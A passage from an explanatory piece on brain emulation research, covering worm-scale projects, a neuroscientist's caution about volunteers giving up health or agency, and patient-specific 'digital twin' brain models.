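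Others are interested in much smaller brains. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks the most promising path begins with a small worm. In the same article, the neuroscientist Emery Brown says careful work on emulation could be tremendously valuable for neuroscience. But he warns that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency for a digital model that isn't really them, a warning that applies most directly to the first volunteers.

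Some researchers now prefer a less ambitious goal for human brains than a complete copy. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports on a review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues, who propose "digital twins" that doctors would keep updating with new measurements of a living patient. These would combine detailed maps of small regions, statistics about typical brains, and scans of the patient's own brain. Such a model might predict how the patient would respond to a drug, but much of its fine wiring would be typical of people in general, so it would be a poor way to preserve one person's values.

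None of these projects needs an emulation more intelligent than its original. Altering one to raise its test scores would make it less useful, because researchers could no longer treat it as a model of the original brain.
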